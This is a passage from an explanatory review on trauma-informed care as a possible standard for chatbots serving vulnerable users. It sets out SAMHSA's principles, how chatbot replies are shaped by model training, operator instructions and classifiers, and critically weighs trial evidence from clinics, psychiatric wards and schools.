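# Trauma-informed care as a standard for conversational AI with vulnerable users

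## What is trauma-informed care?

Trauma-informed care is a way of running a service that takes into account that many of its users have lived through violence, abuse, disaster or other overwhelming events, and that the service itself can make things worse for them. It began in American mental health and addiction services and has since spread to general medicine, schools, child welfare and policing. A dental practice or a housing office can also adopt it, because it doesn't involve treating the trauma itself. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether it could guide chatbots too, since people now tell chatbots about abuse and suicidal thoughts. Kollig, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens*, reviewed 38 publications on mental health chatbots and found none that named the framework as a guide to design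 or evaluation, although all 38 contained language that fitted at least one of its principles.

### What counts as trauma, and how common it is

Services often borrow their definition of trauma from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the US federal agency for mental health and addiction services. SAMHSA (2014) divided trauma into three parts: an event or set of circumstances, the person's experience of it as harmful or life-threatening, and lasting adverse effects on how the person functions or feels. The person's experience matters because two siblings may be removed from the same abusive home on the same day, and only one may find the removal traumatic. The effects range from constant alertness to numbness and avoidance. They can start late, and the person may never connect them with the event.

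SAMHSA's *Practical Guide for Implementing a Trauma-Informed Approach* (2023) changed the agency's 2014 definition of trauma from something that "has" lasting adverse effects to something that "may have" them. A person who recovers quickly and completely from a car crash has not suffered trauma under the 2014 wording, but perhaps has under the 2023 wording. The difference affects how to read the prevalence figures, because surveys mostly count events.

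By that measure, trauma is common. In *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys*, 70.4% of 68,894 respondents reported at least one traumatic event in their lives, and those who did had experienced an average of 2.9 types. The most frequent were the unexpected death of a loved one (31.4%) and witnessing or discovering death or serious injury (23.7%), well ahead of muggings and road accidents. SAMHSA's figure for US adults is higher, at 90%, presumably in part because the two sources list different events. Rates are even higher among people in care. *Implementing Trauma-Informed Care*, a review of research across settings, reports that between 75% and 98% of psychiatric patients have experienced multiple traumas.

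Most of these people do not develop a disorder. NeuRA's *Worldwide prevalence* (2021), a summary by an Australian research institute, uses the same international surveys to estimate that about 3.9% of people have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at some point in their lives. PTSD can involve flashbacks, nightmares and severe anxiety after a traumatic event. The Pan American Health Organization's *Post-traumatic stress disorder* notes that most people recover naturally, and that support from family and friends lowers the risk of PTSD. So a receptionist can safely assume that many people in the waiting room have been through something terrible, but not that any particular one of them is ill.

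### From Harris and Fallot to SAMHSA

Trauma-informed care has several sources that predate the term. *Creating the necessary infrastructure for a trauma-informed system of care*, a paper on services for children, places two of them in the 1980s: the addition of PTSD to the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and the Sanctuary model of the psychiatrist Sandra Bloom. *Introducing the Neuroplastic Narrative* credits Joseph Foderaro with the field's best-known slogan, which replaces "what's wrong with you?" with "what's happened to you?" Much of the pressure for change came from survivors. At Dare to Vision, a conference SAMHSA held in 1994, women described how standard hospital practices had revived memories of earlier abuse. This is usually called retraumatization, meaning renewed symptoms or harm caused by an experience that resembles or revives an earlier trauma. The term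 does not cover passing distress, and how often retraumatization happens is a separate empirical question.

Maxine Harris and Roger Fallot, of the Washington agency Community Connections, first formally described trauma-informed care in 2001 in *Using Trauma Theory to Design Service Systems*. They wrote that trauma-informed services "are not designed to treat symptoms or syndromes" (quoted in Nguyen-Feng, Behrens and Butler, *Trauma-Informed Care*, 2025). Such a service commits to working in a way that suits survivors, whatever its main business, whether addiction treatment or employment counselling. *Developing a Trauma-Informed Social Media Campaign*, a 2026 tutorial, adds that community and Indigenous practice had followed similar principles long before.

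*Trauma-informed or trauma-denied* (Elliott and Fallot, 2005) set out ten principles for putting trauma-informed care into practice, which a working group from nine US study sites had reached through successive rounds of drafting, questionnaires and discussion. SAMHSA then assembled a panel of survivors, clinicians, researchers and policymakers, put a draft online, received comments from about 2,000 people and published its guidance in 2014. The principles therefore rest on consultation and practical experience rather than on tests of one set against another.

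SAMHSA's framework starts from four assumptions. Everyone in the organisation *realises* how widespread trauma is and that people can recover from it. They *recognise* its signs in colleagues as well as clients. They *respond* by building that knowledge into policies and daily procedures. They also *resist retraumatization*. For example, staff understand that putting a neglected child alone in a seclusion room may repeat the original injury.

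The six principles follow. The examples here are from clinics.

1. Safety. Staff and clients should feel physically and psychologically safe, and the clients' own idea of safety counts. In a waiting room this can mean setting out chairs so that people have space between them and can see who is coming in.
2. Trustworthiness and transparency. The organisation makes its decisions openly, so that people know what to expect. An intake worker who asks about something apparently unrelated to the visit explains why the clinic wants to know.
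3. Peer support. People who have lived through trauma help others to recover. An addiction service might hire former clients to lead groups.
4. Collaboration and mutuality. Staff share decisions and try to reduce the difference in power between themselves and clients. A client sits in on the meeting that plans her care, and has a say in who else attends.
5. Empowerment, voice and choice. The service builds on people's strengths and supports their own decisions. SAMHSA's example is a gynaecology clinic that explains an invasive procedure to the patient step by step.
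6. Cultural, historical and gender issues. The organisation works to get past stereotypes and takes account of harm to whole groups. Many intersex people (those born with sex characteristics that do not fit the usual male or female pattern) avoid doctors after repeated examinations for the benefit of trainees. A clinic that knows this asks before bringing a student into the room.

The principles overlap. Explaining a procedure step by step serves transparency and choice about equally, and *Creating Cultures of Trauma-Informed Care (CCTIC)* (Fallot and Harris, 2009) lists clear explanations under safety. A clinic can tolerate this overlap, but it makes it harder for two judges to agree on which principle a given sentence honours.

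Even in a crisis, Elliott and Fallot want the client to keep as much control as possible, so they recommend planning ahead. While the client is well, she and the staff write down what tends to set off a crisis, what calms her and whom to involve. Elliott and Fallot want staff to avoid restraint and involuntary hospitalisation "whenever possible", and to tell clients beforehand when restraint would be used. Their framework therefore allows some coercion, but gives little guidance on when it is acceptable.

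### Universal precaution

Staff usually cannot tell who has a history of trauma, so Harris and Fallot called for "universal precautions", which means treating every client as a possible survivor. The phrase comes from infection control, where hospital workers handle every patient's blood as though it might carry disease. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in a policy that Nguyen-Feng and colleagues reproduce, tells its members to take this approach in all patient interactions and states that patients need not disclose their trauma history to receive such care.

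This is hard to reconcile with SAMHSA's 2023 guide, which recommends universal trauma screening, because screening means asking. Elliott and Fallot also favour asking everyone who applies for mental health or addiction services about past abuse and present danger, but they pair this with an explicit right not to answer. They make the right explicit because some survivors learned as children that they had to comply to receive care. A request from a helper can therefore feel like a condition of getting help, and a right to refuse is of little use to these survivors unless someone mentions it. Fallot and Harris advise keeping the first questions few and simple, and suggest that how staff ask usually matters more than what they ask.

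One objection to trauma-informed care is that it is just good manners and competent service under another name. Elliott and Fallot agree that its principles would benefit anyone, but argue that survivors may be unable to use a service at all without them. Their claim that survivors benefit most could be tested. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether patients benefit.

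### How it differs from treating trauma

Trauma-specific treatment is therapy for the effects of trauma itself. A receptionist should not attempt it, but can practise trauma-informed care. *Effects of trauma-informed approaches in schools*, a systematic review, gives trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy as an example of trauma-specific treatment and warns that writers often confuse the terms. The two are meant to work together, so a trauma-informed clinic either provides the treatment or can refer people elsewhere for it.

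Prolonged exposure, an established treatment for PTSD, illustrates the contrast. The psychologist Edna Foa and colleagues developed it from the idea that avoidance keeps the disorder going, because someone who avoids every reminder never learns that the memory, though painful, is not itself dangerous. Treatment usually takes eight to fifteen weekly sessions. The therapist first explains the reasoning and teaches a breathing exercise. The patient then closes their eyes and recounts the traumatic memory aloud, in detail and in the present tense, several times in a session, and afterwards discusses what came up. Between sessions, the patient listens to a recording of the account and gradually approaches safe places or activities they have been avoiding. Distress rises during the retelling but typically falls over repeated sessions.

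So a recognised treatment deliberately brings on distress that an overcautious service might try to prevent. Trauma-informed writers do not recommend silence either. Elliott and Fallot collected examples of retraumatization, including a psychiatric ward where staff told patients not to bring up old trauma because they were already overwhelmed. This could remind a survivor of an abuser who demanded secrecy. Elliott and Fallot also oppose pushing people to uncover memories. They want people to be allowed to speak, believed, and left to decide how far to go, which is harder to write down as a rule.

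### A framework for organisations

Much of the guidance is about how organisations are run, not about conversation. SAMHSA lists ten areas in which an organisation has to change, including leadership, written policy, the physical environment, staff training, financing and evaluation. It warns against relying on training workshops or one well-meaning leader. The 2023 guide even covers lighting, noise levels and whether people can leave an office door open.

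Fallot and Harris give the most detailed protocol. Staff walk through the building as if they were new clients, from first contact to last, noting whether doors are locked, whether exits are easy to reach and whether clients can choose how the service contacts them. Managers ask job applicants what they know about trauma and consider trauma work in promotions. Fallot and Harris apply every principle to employees too, because they believe frightened or exhausted staff will not make anyone else feel safe. They expect the change to trauma-informed care to take one or two years.

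This breadth makes the framework hard to specify. SAMHSA says that it is offering principles, not a prescribed set of practices, and that its ten areas are not a checklist. The measures Fallot and Harris suggest often concern how clients feel. For example, they propose survey items on whether a client trusts the staff or feels emotionally safe, with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A clinic can learn from the answers, but staff cannot tell from them what to do differently.

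There is also more than one framework. Fallot and Harris use five values: safety, trustworthiness, choice, collaboration and empowerment. SAMHSA folds choice into empowerment and adds peer support and culture. MO Trauma Roundtable's *The MO Model* (2022), from Missouri, adapts the five values and rewrites their definitions to include structural inequality, while the National Child Traumatic Stress Network has its own model for services that work with children and families. *Beyond a trauma-informed approach and towards shame-sensitive practice* proposes replacing trauma-informed care with shame-sensitive practice. In *Which Theoretical Models or Frameworks Are Used to Understand Trauma-Informed Care*, Jørgensen, Scredi and Marcussen (2026) reviewed 23 studies from mental health settings, sorted the underlying theories into seven groups, from neurobiology to organisational science, and concluded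 that trauma-informed care is "not a single model". SAMHSA's framework is the natural one to try on chatbots, mainly because it is widely cited and Kollig and colleagues have already used it that way.

### What shapes a chatbot's reply

A chatbot has rough counterparts to a clinic's staff, policy manual and building, but a user reading a reply usually cannot tell which of these counterparts produced it.

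The mental health chatbots that Kollig and colleagues reviewed, in studies published up to 2024, were largely rule-based prototypes. Designers of a rule-based system write its replies in advance, along with the conditions that trigger each one, so a clinician can read every sentence before any patient does. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude instead use a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, changing those numbers until it becomes good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). For each reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the conversation so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The same message can get different replies on different days, and nobody can read them all beforehand.

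After this first stage, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies and on comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two replies. This safety training produces many familiar behaviours, such as opening with sympathy, suggesting a therapist, and refusing (declining, wholly or partly, to discuss or do what the user asked). It makes some replies much more likely than others but does not guarantee any of them.

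The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, then adds its own instructions. These are ordinary text placed before the conversation and normally hidden from the user. They might name the chatbot, limit it to certain topics or specify what it should do if someone mentions self-harm.

Many products also run classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that score messages for signs of danger such as suicidal intent. If a score passes a threshold, other software responds, for example by displaying a helpline, handing the conversation to a different model or alerting a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are not.

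Finally, the interface is everything around the conversation, such as banners, buttons, age checks and the option to delete a chat. It also includes memory. A language model does not by itself retain information about a user between conversations. The app sends it the transcript each time, sometimes with notes saved from earlier chats, so the operator's design determines whether something a user disclosed in March comes up again in June.

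Suppose a tenant asks a letting agency's chatbot how to end a lease early because a violent former partner has found out the address. The model's safety training may lead it to offer sympathy and a helpline number, while the agency's instructions may restrict it to rent and repairs. A classifier might or might not flag the message, and the web page might have a button that quickly hides the page if someone walks in. Anyone trying to make this exchange trauma-informed would have to work out which of these parts to change, and the agency may control only some of them. If the tenant asks the same question without mentioning the former partner, the classifier has nothing to detect, and any consideration the tenant gets has to come from how the chatbot treats everyone.

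## Does trauma-informed care help patients in clinics and social services?

The most thorough assessment of whether trauma-informed care helps patients is a systematic review by Nguyen-Feng and colleagues, which the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US federal agency that commissions reviews of medical evidence, published in 2025. The reviewers searched five databases, found 3,976 references and included 12 studies. They judged all 12 to be at high risk of bias, meaning that a flaw in how researchers ran each study could have produced its result. They rated the evidence "insufficient" for every outcome, from PTSD symptoms to birth weight. This is the lowest of their four grades, which reviewers use when they have no studies or no confidence in the studies' estimates.

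### The twelve studies

The inclusion criteria explain much of the drop from 3,976 to 12. A study had to report at least one outcome for patients or clients, which ruled out the many evaluations that only asked staff what they had learned. It also needed a comparison, because a ward that grows calmer after staff training might have done so anyway. The researchers had to call their programme trauma-informed and explain what they had changed. Teaching a yoga instructor about trauma, for example, did not qualify unless the instructor then ran the class differently. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues also excluded trauma-specific treatments tested on their own, but allowed those that were part of a wider programme.

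Of the twelve remaining studies, three were of adults and nine were of children, teenagers or their parents. One of the few that measured adult patients' health followed 42 African American patients with probable PTSD at community health centres, many of whom had lived through Hurricane Katrina. Half had a care manager who phoned them over nine months, put them in touch with local services and talked to their doctors. Their PTSD scores fell by 36 points on an 80-point scale, compared with 26 points in the comparison group. A ten-point gap would matter to patients if it were real, but the analysis included only 36 people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Almost a quarter of the care-manager group had dropped out, compared with 5% of the others. Staff at the comparison clinics had also received two hours of training on PTSD and trauma-informed care, so the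 trial could only measure what the rest of the package added.

A maternity clinic for teenagers in Colorado came closer to testing SAMHSA's framework as a whole. The staff made more than thirty changes based on the six principles. For example, patients saw the same clinician throughout pregnancy, and staff would see them however late they arrived. Patients in 2012–2013 attended a median of nine prenatal appointments, compared with six for patients in 2007–2008, and had fewer babies of low birth weight. Black patients' rate of premature birth fell from 14.1% to 8.7%, close to that of other patients. But other changes at the clinic over those five years may have contributed to these differences. The package also included free transport, which would probably raise attendance even without a trauma-informed approach.

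Other studies show why the reviewers distrusted simple before-and-after comparisons. In 44 residential units for young people in Canada, restraint use fell by about 42% after staff training, but the trend over time did not change significantly, so restraint may already have been falling. Assaults and fights fell at two juvenile detention centres after staff training and a short skills course for the young people, but at one centre the passage of time seemed to explain the fall about as well as the programme did. A Swiss study found that no staff in the trained group reported physical aggression from clients at the end, against 24% in the comparison group, but more than two-thirds of the study's data were missing.

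The largest study covered 91,253 children in the Massachusetts child welfare system. Children in areas that had adopted the programme had 15% lower odds of a confirmed report of maltreatment, and about the same odds of removal from home. The programme trained child welfare workers, but it also spread three established trauma treatments across the state. So even a review that excluded stand-alone therapy included some therapy as part of trauma-informed programmes, and it is not known how much of the benefit came from the therapy and how much from the training.

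### A meta-analysis with large effects

*Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs*, a meta-analysis of 13 randomised trials published in September 2025, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports an effect of d = 0.72 for programmes aimed at service providers and d = 1.03 for those aimed at the people receiving services, and recommends widespread adoption.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores vary. Suppose nurses' scores on a quiz about trauma have a standard deviation of 10 points. If trained nurses average 7.2 points more than untrained ones, d is 0.72. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average trained nurse scores higher than about 76% of untrained nurses. That figure would be about 85% for a d of 1.03 and 50% for a d of zero. Researchers conventionally call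 a d of 0.8 large.

Because d has no units, a meta-analysis can average an effect on quiz marks with an effect on depression scores. The average is hard to interpret because a one-standard-deviation change in quiz marks is not as important or unimportant as a one-standard-deviation change in depression scores. A large d also does not rule out bias in the trials behind it.

The two reviews differ first in which studies they included. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues searched through October 2023 and included 12 studies, only four of which were randomized trials. The meta-analysis included 13 trials published before July 2024. The extra nine months are very unlikely to account for the other nine trials, so the federal reviewers presumably rejected, or would have rejected, most of the 13. Some may come from settings outside health care and social services, such as schools, which the federal review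 did not cover.

The outcomes measured probably matter more. *Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs* describes its combined result as an improvement in "trauma-related knowledge, skills, and awareness". For staff, an effect of 0.72 on such measures is believable and not very surprising, since people who have just taken a course on trauma would be expected to do better on questions about it. But a trial that measured only these staff outcomes would not have qualified for the federal review, because it would contain no information about patients.

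The figure of 1.03 for recipients is harder to explain this way. A more considerate intake interview is unlikely to improve patients' outcomes by a whole standard deviation. The meta-analysis found larger effects for mental health outcomes and for programmes with a medical care component, which suggests that some of the 13 trials tested treatment. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues point out that therapies such as prolonged exposure and trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy have the strongest evidence of improving health after trauma. If the meta-analysis counted trials of such therapies as trauma-informed care, we would expect a large effect.

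On this reading, the reviews hardly contradict each other. Staff learn from courses, and therapy for trauma works, but neither finding shows whether patients get healthier when a clinic adopts trauma-informed care. The meta-analysis's recommendation of widespread adoption depends on the claim that they do.

The programmes may also have too little in common for their results to be averaged. A 2024 umbrella review (a review of reviews) in the *Community Mental Health Journal* included 14 systematic reviews, which covered 311 studies and 62 different models of trauma-informed practice. Only 28% of the reviews were of high quality, and half were of low quality. Most of the individual studies were weak, and their findings were mixed. *Implementing Trauma-Informed Care* also found the 157 papers it examined difficult to combine.

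*Trauma-Informed Approaches in Primary Healthcare and Community Mental Healthcare* (Lewis, Bierce and colleagues, 2023) has a narrower scope, covering only programmes meant to change whole organisations. It draws on both quantitative and qualitative studies. A University of Bristol policy briefing connected with this research, *Trauma-informed approaches in healthcare*, describes implementation in the UK as piecemeal and calls for national leadership, a strategy and evidence.

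### What staff learn and what patients notice

Most evaluations in health care measure effects on staff but not on patients. Vishwanath, Waliji and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome measurement in trauma-informed care education across healthcare settings*, examined 28 studies of training for health workers, 23 of them American. The training ranged from a single 25-minute session to a two-and-a-half-year collaboration. Excluding the collaboration, the average was under six hours.

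They sorted the outcomes on a seven-level scale used in medical training. The levels run from attendance and satisfaction with the course, through knowledge, competence and performance at work, to the health of patients and the community. Nearly all the studies had results for the lowest levels, but none measured patients' health. Twenty of the 28 relied on questionnaires their researchers had written, which typically asked staff before and after the course how much they knew or how confident they felt. Only ten followed up later, mostly within three months.

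It can be reasonable to judge training by staff confidence alone. A hospital that gives its dentists a one-hour talk should not expect measurable changes in its patients' health, and Vishwanath and colleagues accept that the right outcome to measure depends on how ambitious the training is. But a hospital that treats staff confidence as evidence that patients benefit is assuming the two are linked, and the few studies that allow a check on this assumption are not encouraging.

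The federal review includes a randomised trial of a six-hour course on communicating with traumatised patients. Thirty primary care doctors took part, and 400 patients rated them. Ratings of rapport rose by only 0.02 on a five-point scale, but this does not show that the course failed, because the average before training was 4.87 and had almost no room to improve. Results were more promising for partnership (roughly, whether the doctor involved the patient), but the gain was clear only among patients with no history of trauma. Those with such a history showed only a positive trend. If the pattern is real, it fits the view that such training teaches good manners that everyone appreciates, and not the claim that survivors benefit most.

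### Trials on psychiatric wards

An easier outcome to count is how often staff on psychiatric wards lock patients alone in a room (seclusion) or physically prevent them from moving (restraint). These practices directly affect patients and are among those that writers on trauma-informed care most want to reduce.

The trial that most clearly tested trauma-informed care, published in 2011 and one of the 12 in the federal review, took place in a large American psychiatric hospital. Five wards introduced the changes in stages and in random order, so researchers could compare each ward with its own earlier results and with wards that had not yet started. Staff were trained in trauma-informed care, rewrote ward rules, dropped expressions such as "security check", involved patients in planning treatment, and added warm paint, plants and comfortable furniture. Over three and a half years, the rate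 of seclusion and restraint fell by 82.3%. The trial is weakened by the fact that all five wards were in one hospital, where new practices could have spread to wards before their scheduled start, and the researchers did not report how much data was missing.

*Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of Reducing Seclusion and Restraint in Secured Care* tested the Six Core Strategies, an American programme built on leadership, staff development, use of data, patient involvement, crisis-prevention tools, and analysis of each incident. The trial covered four high-security wards for men with psychotic illness, with 88 beds in total, at one Finnish hospital. Researchers randomly assigned two wards to the programme and two to carry on as before. On the programme wards, patients met the project team weekly to explain what provoked and what calmed them. Staff and patients drew up individual crisis plans,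 and each morning the team reviewed any violence from the day before. Because many patients and staff found coercion hard to talk about, they made a book about it together instead.

During the six months of supervised practice, time in seclusion or restraint fell from 110 to 56 hours per 100 patient-days on the programme wards and rose from 133 to 150 hours on the other two wards. The share of days on which a patient experienced any seclusion, restraint or room observation fell from 30% to 15% on the programme wards and from 25% to 19% on the other two. Violence, which had been the staff's main fear, did not increase.

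These are large differences, but four wards is a very small sample. At the start, violence occurred on 1.1% of patient-days on the programme wards and 0.1% on the others, so random assignment had not produced similar groups. The programme wards also received a great deal of outside help. On the other hand, every ward in the hospital had heard about the project and its aims, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

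A larger Finnish trial had less favourable results. In *An Evidence-Based Educational Intervention for Reducing Coercive Measures in Psychiatric Hospitals*, Välimäki, Lantta and colleagues (2022) randomised 15 whole hospitals, with 28 wards, which made ideas less likely to spread between groups. Nurses in the education group had eight months of lectures, workshops and visits, followed by ten months of encouragement. Seclusions fell from 15.1 to 14.3 per 100 patients in the education group and rose from 13.9 to 18.7 in the comparison group, so most of the difference came from the comparison wards getting worse. Forced injections rose from 7.6 to 11.9 per 100 patients in the education group, a significantly larger rise than in the comparison group (9.9 to 11.8). Välimäki and colleagues call the effect on seclusion limited and do not know why injections increased. Some staff may have replaced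 one form of coercion with another, in which case counting only seclusions would overstate the benefit.

The English trial of a programme called Safewards avoided that problem by counting eight kinds of "containment" together, including forced medication. Bowers, James and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards*, recruited 31 wards at 15 randomly chosen hospitals in and around London. Sixteen wards introduced ten small changes. For instance, nurses had to mention something good about each patient at shift handover. They also looked out for bad news a patient might be about to receive, and explained frightening incidents to everyone afterwards. The other 15 wards received a programme to improve the staff's own health, with pedometers and healthy snacks. The researchers told both groups to expect calmer wards, so that expectations alone would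 not favour either group.

On shifts with at least one incident, Safewards reduced conflict such as aggression, self-harm and attempts to abscond by 15% compared with the control condition of snacks and pedometers. Containment fell by about 23%, based on the rate ratio of 0.768 in the results section of Bowers and colleagues' paper. The abstract gives 26.4%, and the journal has since published a correction to the paper. The number of shifts with no incidents did not change significantly.

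More than half of the nurses' end-of-shift reports were missing in the final phase, at similar rates in both groups. The researchers calculated that the missing data would cancel the containment result if the Safewards wards had one extra event per missing shift and the other wards had no such increase. The average at the start was about 1.3 events per shift, so the missing shifts would have to have been far worse than the recorded ones. This is possible, since busy nurses skip forms, but it would have to have happened mainly on the Safewards wards.

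Staff reported using 89% of the Safewards changes, but researchers who visited two or three times a week found visible evidence for 38%. Some of the changes leave nothing to see, so the true figure probably lies between the two. The gap is still a reason for caution about any study that relies on staff reports. Conflict also fell and patients' behaviour improved under Safewards, although the measures of staff attitudes showed no advantage for it. Training studies typically find better attitudes but do not look at patients. Staff attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to whether patients benefit, whether or not those attitudes improve.

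These trials differ in how far they test trauma-informed care. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues did not search for similar programmes under other names, which explains why neither the Finnish trials nor Safewards appear among their 12. The Six Core Strategies have a good claim to count as trauma-informed care. Te Pou's *The Six Core Strategies service review tool*, from a New Zealand organisation that supports the mental health workforce, connects them with a trauma-informed ward culture. The Finnish version taught staff about the trauma that seclusion can cause and used a questionnaire about patients' traumatic experiences. Safewards has a weaker claim. Its patient meetings resemble peer support and its explanations after incidents resemble transparency, but none of its ten changes concerns trauma, and its underlying theory is about conflict in general. Välimäki and colleagues tested education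 aimed at reducing coercion, which is a goal of trauma-informed care but not the framework itself.

Reviews of less rigorous studies report results similar to those of most of these trials. *What are effective strategies for implementing trauma-informed care*, on young people in psychiatric and residential care, concludes that comprehensive programmes may reduce seclusion, restraint and injuries, but calls the science "quite underdeveloped". Scheuner and Mark (2025), in *Trauma-Informed Care in the UK*, found 12 studies of acute psychiatric care and report less restraint and seclusion after trauma-informed care was introduced. Less coercion is therefore the best-supported benefit for patients, at least where managers change how the whole ward works. However, coercion can fall without any improvement in patients' trauma symptoms, such as nightmares.

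### Insufficient evidence and the question of harm

Defenders of trauma-informed care reply that insufficient evidence does not show that the approach has no effect. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues make this point themselves, and encourage family doctors to use their judgement about which parts to adopt.

A study's failure to find a benefit is evidence against one only if the study would probably have detected it. A trial that analyzed 36 patients would miss most benefits of a realistic size, and a rapport scale on which doctors start at 4.87 out of 5 leaves little room to measure improvement. Nobody has yet run a trial in which finding no benefit would be strong evidence against trauma-informed care.

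However, the reply is a weaker defence of trauma-informed care than some supporters would like. Most of the 12 studies lean favourable, but weak studies often do. Programmes tend to begin when managers are already determined to improve things, and researchers may not publish disappointing results, a possibility Nguyen-Feng and colleagues raise explicitly. The evidence is also too poor to rule out either benefit or harm.

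The evidence is thinnest on harms. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues state in their draft review that the studies collected no information on harms or unintended consequences. That is slightly too strong, since their own table lists removals from home and maltreatment as harms for the Massachusetts study, and neither rose. Their summary of the final report lists harms, such as more aggression from patients, among the outcomes of interest but gives no separate finding for them.

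There are some hints elsewhere. Most patients in the studies that Scheuner and Mark reviewed felt safer and more in control of their treatment, but others felt forced to relive their trauma. A service can evidently adopt the framework and still do the thing it exists to prevent, perhaps because staff who have learned that trauma matters start asking about it. In the first Finnish hospital, reports of patients attacking staff went up from 13 in the year before the project to 22 in its second year. Yet the sick days that resulted fell from 114 to 40, and the researchers suspect that staff had simply begun to report minor incidents. (Staff lost 165 days that same year to injuries from practising on each other how to manage violent patients.)

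A programme that did no direct harm could still leave patients worse off if even an afternoon of training took time away from effective treatment. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues call trauma-informed care expensive to introduce, and note that primary care staff already lack the time to provide everything that guidelines recommend. It is therefore much easier to justify a change that takes little time or money, such as explaining a question before asking it, than a two-year reorganisation.

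Nguyen-Feng and colleagues suggest testing components separately before testing whole systems, which would help with this choice. The 2011 ward trial allowed some comparison of components because the wards introduced them in random order. Changes to the surroundings were most strongly associated with the fall in seclusion and restraint. This category covered regular meetings between staff and patients as well as paint, rugs and plants, so a chatbot could copy only part of it.

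## Does trauma-informed practice help pupils in schools?

Schools adopted trauma-informed practice well before anyone had properly tested whether it helps pupils. *Effects of trauma-informed approaches in schools*, a 2019 review published by the Campbell network for reviews of social policy research, found no studies that qualified among 9,102 references. A study needed a proper comparison group and at least one outcome for pupils, such as behaviour, grades or trauma symptoms. The school also had to have changed at least two of three things: staff training, services for traumatised pupils, and how the school ran. The reviewers read 67 studies in full and rejected 49 for their design, 12 because the programme was not a trauma-informed approach, five because the school had changed only one of the three things, and one because it did not take place in a school.

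By then at least 17 American states had introduced the approach in some of their schools. The reviewers advised schools to "proceed with caution", partly because nobody knew whether the approach could do harm. The approach kept spreading anyway. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Trauma Informed Schools UK* cites an October 2023 survey in which 38% of secondary teachers in England said their school trained teachers in trauma-informed practice.

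A study from Northern Ireland is typical of the better evidence from this period. *An Evaluation of Whole-School Trauma-Informed Training Intervention Among Post-Primary School Personnel* (MacLochlainn, Kirby and colleagues, 2022) compared staff at one secondary school, who were given a two-day workshop, with staff at two other schools. Six months later, the trained staff had more favourable attitudes to trauma-informed care and less burnout. The school had joined because it was suspending and expelling so many pupils, but the study did not measure whether suspensions or expulsions changed. With only one trained school, the effect of a new head of year or a calmer intake could also be mistaken for an effect of the workshop.

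### Randomising whole schools

In April 2026 the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that pays for research on preventing youth violence, published two much larger trials, which it had funded jointly with the Home Office. Researchers assigned whole schools at random (cluster randomisation), because a teacher who learns a new way to handle an outburst will use it with every pupil in the room.

Pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so a hundred pupils from one school provide less information than a hundred from different schools. A standard correction divides the number of pupils by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. In the trial of the More Good Days at School programme, m was about 129 and ρ about 0.01. The sample was still large after this correction, because the 6,959 pupils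 in the main analysis provided as much information as roughly 3,000 pupils each from a different school.

The main outcome in both trials was externalising behaviour, meaning difficulties that a child directs outwards, such as losing their temper, fighting or being unable to sit still. Internalising difficulties, such as worry, low mood and trouble with friends, are directed inwards. Pupils rated themselves on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 20, with higher scores meaning more problems. The choice of outcome reflects the funder's interest in violence, but trauma-informed practice might help quiet, anxious pupils more than disruptive ones.

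### More Good Days at School

Stepanous, Lereya and colleagues (2026), in *More Good Days at School*, randomised 62 secondary schools with 13,900 pupils, mostly aged 12 to 14. Trainers offered all staff at 31 of the schools seven hours of training. Two hours covered the brain, attachment and child development, two covered how trauma shows up in behaviour, and three covered emotion coaching, in which the adult names and accepts a child's feeling, sets a limit on the behaviour and then helps to solve the problem. Senior leaders and pastoral staff had further courses, and senior leaders also reviewed their school's behaviour policy with the trainers.

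The programme made no detectable difference to behaviour. The estimated effect was 0.014 standard deviations in the direction of more problems (95% interval −0.047 to 0.076). A standard deviation was about four points on the 20-point scale, so even the favourable end of the interval is an improvement of only a fifth of a point. Most trials in health care were too small for a null result to be informative, but this one was precise enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit, provided that the pupils missing from the analysis did not distort the result.

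The other pupil outcomes did not clearly improve either. The programme's designers expected better relationships with teachers to improve behaviour, but relationship scores were almost the same in both groups (−0.017). Pupils who reported good relationships with teachers partway through the trial did tend to have fewer behaviour problems at the end. So relationships may matter, as the designers expected, but the training may have failed to improve them.

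Pupils at the trained schools reported slightly more bullying by others (0.086). This result came closest to statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.019, or 0.057 after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Stepanous and colleagues suggest that a less punitive approach may have allowed bullying to continue. Some pupils told interviewers that staff mistook bullying for joking, but no evidence links this to the programme, and the difference in reported bullying could easily be due to chance.

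A defender of the programme could argue that it barely took place. Staff attended 29% of sessions on average, and under 6% at the worst-attended school. Only one school got 80% of its staff to any of the whole-school sessions. Trainers recorded some sessions because few people, or none, had turned up. Staff mostly blamed their workload, which may not be a problem for software. The evaluators also estimated the effect in schools with better attendance, though this meant only about 42% or more. The estimate again leaned towards more behaviour problems (0.123), but the interval ran from −0.152 to 0.399. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what the training would do if everyone attended, and more about what happens when ordinary, overstretched schools sign up for it.

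### Trauma Informed Schools UK

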